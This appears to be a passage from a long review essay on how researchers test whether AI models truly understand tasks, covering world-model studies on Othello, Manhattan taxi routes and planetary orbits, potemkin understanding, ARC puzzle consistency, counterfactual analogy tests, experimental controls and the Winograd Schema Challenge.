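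Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts only because the networks use few layers. Counting presses is a valid way to track the switch, unlike using grass to identify a cow. Yet the trained networks failed much as networks that rely on grass do. Half of the training inputs were presses, and accuracy on the switch dropped as that share changed. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. The network probably counted correctly but had learnt which totals were even only for the totals it saw in training. In a hundred random inputs the total is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a total of 80 would be new to it.

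Networks that update a single state after every input kept perfect accuracy in the same tests, as did transformers that learnt to write down each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent text. Writing out steps can therefore help a method extend further.

But skipping the steps does not by itself show poor understanding. Someone who counts the presses and checks for an even total understands the switch as well as someone who follows it press by press. The network's problem was that it lacked a general rule for even numbers.

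### What counts as a world model

The on-or-off state of the light is a tiny example of the world models researchers hope to find on a larger scale. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which the system uses to produce its answers. A network with a world model of a board game would represent where the pieces are and how each move changes the board.

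One way researchers test for world models is to look for the world's states inside the network, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple program that learns to read some fact, such as the position of a game piece, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

The other way relies only on what the network predicts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, apply it to domains that work like automata. Let W(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q. Let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model allows after sequence s, meaning that it gives each step a probability above some small threshold, such as 1%. The model has recovered the domain if

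M(s) = W(q) for every sequence s that leads to state q

This has two consequences that researchers can check. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is legal from only one of those states, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

Earlier studies mostly tested whether the model's next move was legal. A model that always passes this test must have recovered the domain, but one that nearly always passes may have recovered nothing. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game like Connect 4 on a grid of seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

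Their own test is much more demanding, but it measures only behaviour. A vast lookup table like Block's would pass it without representing any board, and a network with an accurate map could fail it by using the map badly.

### Othello

Othello became the standard example after Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on written records of games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but the networks learnt to predict legal moves, and probes could recover the board position from their internal activations. The team also investigated whether these representations affected the networks' predictions. The results were evidence that a network trained only to predict what comes next can learn to represent the states underlying a sequence.

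Vafa and colleagues retested two of these networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made up of legal moves. Both had done about equally well on the older tests, but on pairs of openings that lead to the same board, the synthetic-game network scored 98% and the championship network 0%.

The difference also showed when the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones. With one move in ten replaced, the synthetic-game network still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network. A probe's success therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can use its representation of the board when play becomes unusual. The championship network also had less chance to learn to handle unusual play, since strong players rarely make random moves.

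### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The best-known application of the test uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Vafa and colleagues wrote each journey as a sequence containing an origin, a destination and then directions such as "north" or "south-west". They trained some transformers on the shortest routes between two points, some on routes that varied as if to avoid traffic, and some on random walks. For the first three results in the table, the researchers supplied the beginning of each route. The models generated the whole route only in the test of valid routes without detours.

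| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid routes | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In normal conditions, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid. The random-route model held up much better. It failed often only when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns. Even then, 74% of its routes were valid when the replacements were random, and 51% were valid when the researchers chose the turns to which the model gave the lowest probability.

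The team also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. They started with the true intersections and added a false street only when a model's route required one. Even the random-route model produced a tangled map, with streets that ran east but were labelled north-west and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

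The 50% score in the table makes the model look worse than it is. For each pair of routes to the same place, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route. The pair failed if even one continuation contained a turn that the model gave a probability below 1% after the other route. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of only 2.3% per continuation would produce a score of 50%, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. The shortest-route model's 10% would correspond to a failure rate of about 7%. These inconsistencies are real, but a model could have them and still treat most continuations correctly.

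### The map inside the random-route model

A model can give bad directions because its internal map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-route model's internals to find out which explanation applied, and reported the results in *World Modeling in Transformers*. Beckmann and Queloz also wrote the paper on polyphony, so the two papers are not independent.

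They found a distinct pattern of internal numbers for each intersection. They could use these patterns to read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the model used the patterns, they took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its real location, and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 200 such trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the false location 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

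The model also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and supplied a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection increased the most in 77% of cases. A separate part of the model's internal numbers represented the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places, which showed that knowing the streets was a separate ability from knowing which way to go.

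The errors arose because the model has to fit patterns for about 4,500 intersections into lists of 1,600 numbers. The patterns overlap, so activating one partly activates others. This causes little trouble on journeys like those in training. But the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map covered a median distance of 32 moves, while training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakened and the interference grew. The model then sometimes made a turn that would have been legal at another intersection. The random errors that Vafa and colleagues added to correct routes imitate this poorly, because mistakes follow a different pattern when the position signal is weak.

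The overlap also did less harm than it might have, because intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar patterns. Confusing two of them often didn't affect whether the next turn was legal, and the model could then use its record of recent positions to correct itself.

The same-state test partly measured how well the model handled hard journeys. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model represented both routes as having reached the same, correct intersection, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

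This is convincing evidence that the random-route model contains a good map and uses it. It is less clear that losing track of its position explains all its failures. When the team strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of legal rides on the long journeys rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with deliberately awkward detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and the same-state score from 52% to 69%. The correction may have been too crude, or something else may have been wrong as well.

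The original conclusion also holds for the other two models. Positions could be read with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17% in the one trained with traffic. An older probe had read the position correctly 91% or 92% of the time in these models, but that figure averages over test rides, which can hide many poorly represented intersections. Surprisingly, the model that found the best routes had a poor map, whereas a person who could find the shortest way between almost any two points in Manhattan would surely know the streets. The training data probably explains the poor map, since random wandering covers places and turns that efficient routes never do.

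### Orbits without a law of force

Astronomers could predict planets long before they could explain their motion. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which gives very accurate positions. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a force between any two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

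Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained one on simulated orbits from many solar systems, and it predicted planets' paths accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on the planet. How a model generalises from so few examples reveals how it organises the subject. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should learn to predict the force easily.

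It did not. The model predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers used a program to find a formula that fit its predictions, the formula made no physical sense. It also changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the model had learnt a collection of local rules instead of one law.

The method also works in domains with discrete states, such as board games. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few of the labels, and repeat this with many different labellings. The model should then give the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and often different predictions for inputs that lead to different states. On Othello, the models tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Models that scored better on this test were also better at learning other tasks based on the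 state.

The training task in the orbit study did not require the network to calculate forces. Continuing an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be, and Kepler made such predictions without Newton's law. The result is therefore strong evidence that the network lacked Newton's model, but much weaker evidence that it had no model of orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the network received positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the representations only roughly followed the bins' order in space, and a circular orbit appeared in them as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a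 network can't find a law about distance without a good map of space. This is plausible, but they measured only the first representation of each position. The network predicted orbits accurately, so its later layers may have recovered much of the spatial information missing from the first.

They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. These networks learnt to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. A further change led to Newton's approach. Over a short time step Δt, the law of gravity gives approximately

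next position = 2 × current − previous − (GM × current / r³) × Δt²

where M is the Sun's mass, positions are measured from the Sun, and r is the planet's distance from it. Only the last two positions matter. When Liu and colleagues limited the network's attention to the very recent past, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, and it developed internal representations of the force instead.

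Limiting attention gave the network a considerable hint, because it built in the fact that the recent past is enough for prediction. Their benchmark was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a sun of constant mass. Still, nobody gave the network the law itself. The 2025 finding therefore holds for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, but not for transformers in general.

### Worlds described in words

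The networks for games, taxis and orbits received only moves, turns or positions, whereas a language model learns about the world from text. Freeborn therefore asks separately whether a language model understands language and whether that understanding gives it a model of what the language describes.

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues applied the same-state test to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers also gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether each of up to five further statements could be true. GPT-4 was consistent on all the statements for only 21% of the pairs. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, was consistent for 53%.

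This test is also strict, but strictness explains less of the low score than it did for the taxi model. If GPT-4's inconsistencies were independent, it would have had to judge about 27% of the statements differently to score 21%. That is a high rate of inconsistency for a world with only six possible arrangements. All eight models are at least two years old, so we can infer little about current models from these figures, but they clearly show that a system can solve every complete puzzle without keeping reliable track of what incomplete clues allow.

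## Tests of whether a right answer has the right basis

To look for circuits and maps, researchers need access to a network's internal numbers, which companies seldom give to outsiders for their leading models. Most researchers have only a model's answers, so they look for questions that a model with the wrong basis would answer incorrectly. They can ask for the same knowledge in another form, change a detail, ask for reasons, or remove the information the answer should depend on.

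### Explaining a concept and using it

An exam tests a tiny fraction of a subject, yet a good mark usually means that the student understands it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because people get a concept wrong in only a small number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

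They put this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each piece a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation get right:

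if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if its own interpretation f passes the same questions but is wrong elsewhere:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A model's score on a test made for people is a valid measure of its ability only if models cannot misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do.

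In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers.

To find out how common such cases are, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

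| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on tasks where guessing would be right half the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that this inflates the results. The objection is fair for classification, but the post halves all three rates, although the paper doubled only one.

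The post's other objection is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, and students often memorise a definition that they can't apply. If so, a correct definition alone is a poor test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this and also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on ten further questions, so for the models, a few right answers were a poor guide to the next ones. But they still have no data to support their claim that no person would show the same pattern. Some of the "errors" may also be matters of opinion, because the questions on bias relied on experts' judgements of whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed a given bias.

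Another of their tests checks whether a model agrees with itself. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether what it wrote is an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The figure was 2% or less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, so language models are not inherently this inconsistent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also found that reasoning models did better than most others on questions about what people believe. Their lead was clearest on a benchmark that gives credit only if the model answers every question of a type correctly.

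Reasoning did not help on a third test, in which each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not agree with its own answer. o3-mini graded incorrectly 33% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. Mancoridis and colleagues call such rates a lower bound on potemkins, since a grader may also accept wrong answers. But the method counts every slip as a misunderstanding, and people make slips even about things they understand.

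### One rule, five uses

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 of the ARC grid puzzles. Besides producing the usual output grid, each model had to use the puzzle's rule in five other ways, each in a fresh conversation:

1. Write a computer program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it.
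3. Invent a new pair that does.
4. Repair a pair that doesn't.
5. Work back from an output grid to a possible input.

The models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five other tests for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five for only 1% to 8%. The ranking of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the fewest correct grids but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which scored almost ten percentage points higher on grids.

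Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore checked whether asking for different uses exposes more failures than asking for one use repeatedly. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, five different tests found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and one test repeated five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of inventing new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating any one test would also reveal.

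The paper also reports that models contradict rules that they have stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program and then made a mistake in another task that used the same rule, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is weak evidence of contradiction, because a fully correct program would never agree with a wrong answer. Some did agree because programs counted as correct if they passed the puzzle's own examples, and such programs may still fail on others. It would be more informative to know how often models and people make these mistakes after writing a correct program.

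The study does show that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has a dependable rule. For 15 of the 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely, it failed at least one of ten new versions. The study mostly used low reasoning settings, and stronger models have appeared since.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more extensively whether models can apply the same rule repeatedly. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models struggle to be consistent, but it can also be read more favourably. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles.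 A score anywhere near 24% means that correct answers are concentrated in certain puzzles, as they would be if the model had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a faulty one for others.

### Altered alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy that included puzzles like this one. But GPT-3 was trained on text from the web, which may have included many such puzzles and certainly included the alphabet.

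Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and it did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved different numbers of letters, up to 20, and also tried alphabets made of symbols. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* gives an example that swaps only b and u, so the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. Here, if aucd changes to auce, then qrst changes to qrsb. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer qrsu.

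People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did substantially worse on the altered ones. The samples were large, with 1,876 human answers on the simplest type of puzzle alone. Lewis and Mitchell found similar results with variations on most of the other 2023 analogy tests. They concluded that the models' skill was less general than the original scores suggested.

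Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. A solver has to count along an unfamiliar list to find the letter after t, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to find each letter's position, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. Without the program, it did as badly as the critics had reported.

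This is convincing evidence about where GPT-4 went wrong. The program gave the letters' positions, but GPT-4 still had to work out that the last letter should be replaced by its successor, and it did. The reply doesn't fully restore the 2023 claim, because people can find the next letter in a list without a program. GPT-4 could work out the analogy but lacked this minor skill, which people use without noticing.

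A change that keeps a puzzle's idea the same can still make the puzzle harder to solve, sometimes for everyone. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a study in which GPT-4 added numbers such as 27 and 62 in base ten and in base nine. It did far better in base ten. But in base ten the answer is 89 and requires no carrying, while in base nine it is 100 and requires carrying twice.

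Rewording a sentence adds less extra work. Erik Arakelyan's group gave six language models pairs of sentences such as "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" and "Sweat built up upon his face", and asked whether the first implied the second. For pairs that a model judged correctly, the group then reworded the second sentence, for example to "The sweat had built up on his face". With sentences from outside the training data, models changed as many as 58% of their decisions. Some of those changes probably reflect lucky guesses, since the selected pairs included any that a model had guessed correctly. But lucky guesses can hardly explain all the changes if the models' high scores on the original sentences reflected real ability.

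All the models in these studies of variation date from 2024 or earlier.

### Reasons as well as answers

Suppose [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. A solver who doubles every number will turn [5, 6] into [10, 12]. A solver whose rule is to double the first number and then the second will get the same answer, but that rule doesn't cover a list of three numbers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A2RBench* to show why a test should ask for the rule as well as the answer. They had a language model sort the reasoning behind correct answers into three kinds: flawed logic, a rule that works but is needlessly complicated or specific, and the simplest general rule.

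In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a ConceptARC study from Mitchell's group, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had people classify the rules that solvers gave for their answers. When the output grid was correct, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and has to return the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as digits, said to take the digits that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were assigned different digits, even though the puzzle would be the same.

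The table covers correct grids only. The models received text and could run Python programs.

| | Intended rule | Fits the examples but unintended | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The 90% for people leaves out the last column, which assumes that their unclear rules were as good as their clear ones. If all the unclear rules were bad, 26% of people's correct grids would have had the wrong basis, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, because someone who types a vague description has probably just not bothered to write a better one, and people saw colours, so they couldn't have used patterns in the digits. The real gap is therefore probably large, but the round numbers make it look more certain than it is. Some of it may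 also come from the use of digits, since nobody has tested whether people given the puzzles as numbers would take the same shortcuts.

Even a clear rule is only partial evidence of how a solver reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that a model's stated rule would produce the text grid it gave, right or wrong, in 92% to 98% of cases. This match doesn't show that the model used the rule to make the grid, because it could have found the grid in some other way and then described it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this when it said that it had carried the one in a sum. Different rules can also lead to the same grid. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, only two outputs were plausible, so o3 could be right about half the time with a rule that ignored direction. Stated rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's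 rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

A model's written working has a similar weakness. Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri's team found GPT models sometimes multiplied long numbers correctly after writing steps that were completely wrong. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) found that models usually predicted the outcome of a physical scene correctly even when they passed only three or four of five subtests of the knowledge they seemed to need. Passing all five barely raised their accuracy. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, although lucky guesses would also weaken the link between subtest results and accuracy.

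Where a model's weights are available, researchers can compare its stated reasons with its internal representations. Mondorf and colleagues found that models represented puzzles as similar when the puzzles called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, but not when they involved the same concept, such as inside and outside. This suggests that the operation was more prominent than the concept. It doesn't show that the concept was absent, because a model that correctly recolours only the objects inside a box must somehow have identified which ones are inside.

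### Withholding what the answer depends on

In a control experiment, the tester removes some information and checks whether the subject still answers correctly. Pfungst removed the suspected cue by keeping the horse Clever Hans from seeing the questioner, and Hans failed. A tester can instead remove the information that the task is supposed to be about. A model that uses this information should then do no better than guessing.

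Ananya describes a control of this second kind on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. In one item, a storm sends a tree crashing through the speaker's roof, and the speaker says, "Now, I have to get it removed." The model has to say whether "it" means the tree or the roof. The item's twin replaces "removed" with "repaired", which changes the answer from the tree to the roof. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model may be able to answer from word statistics alone, without the knowledge of storms and houses that the item seems to require.

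Yanai Elazar's group gave the language model RoBERTa versions of such items that made no sense, so that a person could only guess. RoBERTa had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases. On the nonsense it was still right at least 60% of the time. If it knew the answer to a share s of the items from leftover cues and guessed the rest, then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.6

which makes s 20%. So the cues gave away about one item in five. The other 20 points of its original score depended on something that the nonsense versions lacked, though that something may have been further word statistics and not common sense.

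The control also doesn't show how RoBERTa answered when it had the intact sentences. It shows that the cues were enough for some items, but a model that can answer from cues alone may still use the full meaning when it is available. To show that a model depends on a cue, a tester has to change the cue without changing the meaning, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

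The same kind of control works for other models. A vision-language model asked the colour of the banana in a photograph will probably say yellow even without the photograph, so a benchmark full of such questions is a poor test of how well it interprets images. Likewise, if a model predicts people's choices in a psychology experiment just as well without the experiment's instructions, its predictions don't depend on understanding the task.

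Controls rule out only the explanations researchers have thought of. Mitchell's lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* illustrates this with a long dispute over a study of babies. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all then reached for the helper, and the researchers ran controls to exclude simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only after being helped. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, the infants' preference changed, and when it bounced in both places, they chose each puppet equally often. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppets had made the climber's goal hard to see. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no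 significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

### Tests that hide an ability

A model can also answer wrongly despite having the ability being tested. Mitchell gives an example from a 2024 paper by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. Another is to compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". Several small language models did poorly when asked but gave higher probabilities to the grammatical sentences. They had learned the grammar but not the separate skill of answering questions about it.

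When Beger and colleagues showed the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures instead of digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 24% of the puzzles. For o3 the figures were 29% and 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they lost credit for rules they had grasped. On the text version without Python, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rises from 60% to 73% if the marker accepts correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

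Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed six physics benchmarks and found faults in all of them, such as wrong reference answers and questions that left out a necessary assumption. These faults accounted for 63% of the errors the experts audited. On two benchmarks, grading mistakes were the main problem. In every corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the questions at least once in four attempts. As the paper notes, the average over the four attempts is a better measure of reliability.

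Beger and colleagues cite Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) and Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) among the papers that argue for separating performance from competence in AI research. Judging a machine by human standards can make it look worse than it is. The tester may overlook a demand that people meet without effort, such as finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, or may dismiss a sound method because no person would use it. Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59, for example, is odd but works. Beger and colleagues are careful not to call an unintended rule incorrect if it fits the examples.

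*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to inferring from a failure that a model lacks an ability. The inference is valid only if a system either has an ability at the human level or doesn't have it at all. Most abilities come in degrees, and a model that misclassifies 28% of examples still performs well above chance. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from the potemkin results that models understand none of these concepts, but it doesn't solve the problem for a user who needs the concept applied correctly every time.

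Researchers also risk excusing every failure by blaming an obstacle that hides the model's ability. Webb and colleagues avoided this by removing the obstacle they blamed and showing that GPT-4 then succeeded. Without such a test, the claim that a model has a hidden ability is no better supported than the claim that a high score proves ability.

### Six principles applied to one diagnosis

Mitchell's lecture sets out six principles for testing, drawn mainly from research on babies and animals, that work well as a procedure. Suppose a company says its model understands iron-deficiency anaemia because it correctly answered 95% of a set of exam questions about anaemia.

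Mitchell's first principle is to watch for our own habit of seeing human qualities in nonhumans. A monkey that seems to smile is actually terrified, and a model that writes like an experienced doctor may not reason like one. So before a fluent explanation can sway them, testers should decide which answers would count against the company's claim.

The second test is to doubt the favoured explanation and design controls for the alternatives. For example, exam questions may typically describe patients with iron deficiency as tired young women with heavy periods. The tester can delete the blood results from every question that can't be answered without them. If the score hardly changes, the model has been answering from the description of the patient.

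The next step is to test the model on variations of the case. Changing the units for haemoglobin or the patient's job should not affect the diagnosis, but replacing low iron stores with normal ones should change it, even if the patient is still a tired young woman. A model that passes both kinds of test is using the relevant evidence and ignoring irrelevant details.

The fourth principle is curiosity about the mechanism. The tester can have the model explain each diagnosis and check whether the explanation would lead to that diagnosis. If the company allows access to the model's internals, researchers can look for features that represent low iron and suppress them, as they did with preeclampsia in Haiku. If the diagnosis changed, that would be much better evidence of how the model reached it than the model's explanation.

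The fifth test is to separate performance from competence. If the model fails on a photograph of a laboratory report, the tester should type out the numbers and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was in reading the photograph. That still matters to a clinic that works from photographs, but it doesn't count against the model's knowledge of anaemia.

Mitchell's last principle is to study failures and value negative results. The 5% of cases the model gets wrong may be scattered at random, or they may be almost entirely patients with thalassaemia. If they are mostly thalassaemia patients, the model has probably learnt that small, pale red cells always mean iron deficiency, and it will recommend iron to people who aren't iron deficient.

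## What success on new tasks and unsolved problems shows

Instead of ruling out shortcuts one at a time, a tester can give a system a task so new or so hard that no shortcut could solve it. Success on such a task supports the best argument that high performance does indicate understanding:

1. The system can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had it or because the testers kept it secret.
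2. No superficial cue leads to the answer.
3. So the system worked out the answer from how the parts of the problem fit together.
4. Being able to do this for new problems in a subject is most of what it means to understand the subject.

Philosophers who treat understanding as a cluster of abilities could accept the fourth step, though Searle would not. The second step needs the most scrutiny, because people have been wrong before about which tasks require understanding.

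### Chess and pronouns

People once saw mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, chess began to look like a matter of calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) cite chess as an example of a shifting standard and repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of AI: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

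Deep Blue did teach people something about chess, even if this looks like moving the goalposts. It won by searching enormous numbers of positions, so a player evidently doesn't need general intelligence to win. Whether Deep Blue understood *chess* is a separate question, and its defeat of the champion is some evidence that it did.

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, as nearly everyone can. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. In the standard example, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small. Readers know which object "it" means without noticing that there was a choice, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

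Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain how the design prevents programs from succeeding by using simple cues. The tester uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A program that always picks the nearest noun is right for one sentence of a pair and wrong for the other, so it averages 50%. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association, such as a pair in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow.

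In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of the schemas right. Language models then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. By the time Melanie Mitchell wrote *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* for Quanta Magazine, they had reached about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the same as people.

Mitchell did not conclude that the models had common sense. Many of the schemas allowed the word associations that the rules were meant to exclude. In one of her examples, a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, or slower, and the words "sports car" and "fast" often occur together. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence responded with WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences filtered to remove those that a fairly simple program could solve. Models did much worse on it at first, but larger ones soon scored close to 90%, compared with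 94% for people. But the filter had removed the twins of some sentences. When a follow-up study used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, the models again scored well below people.

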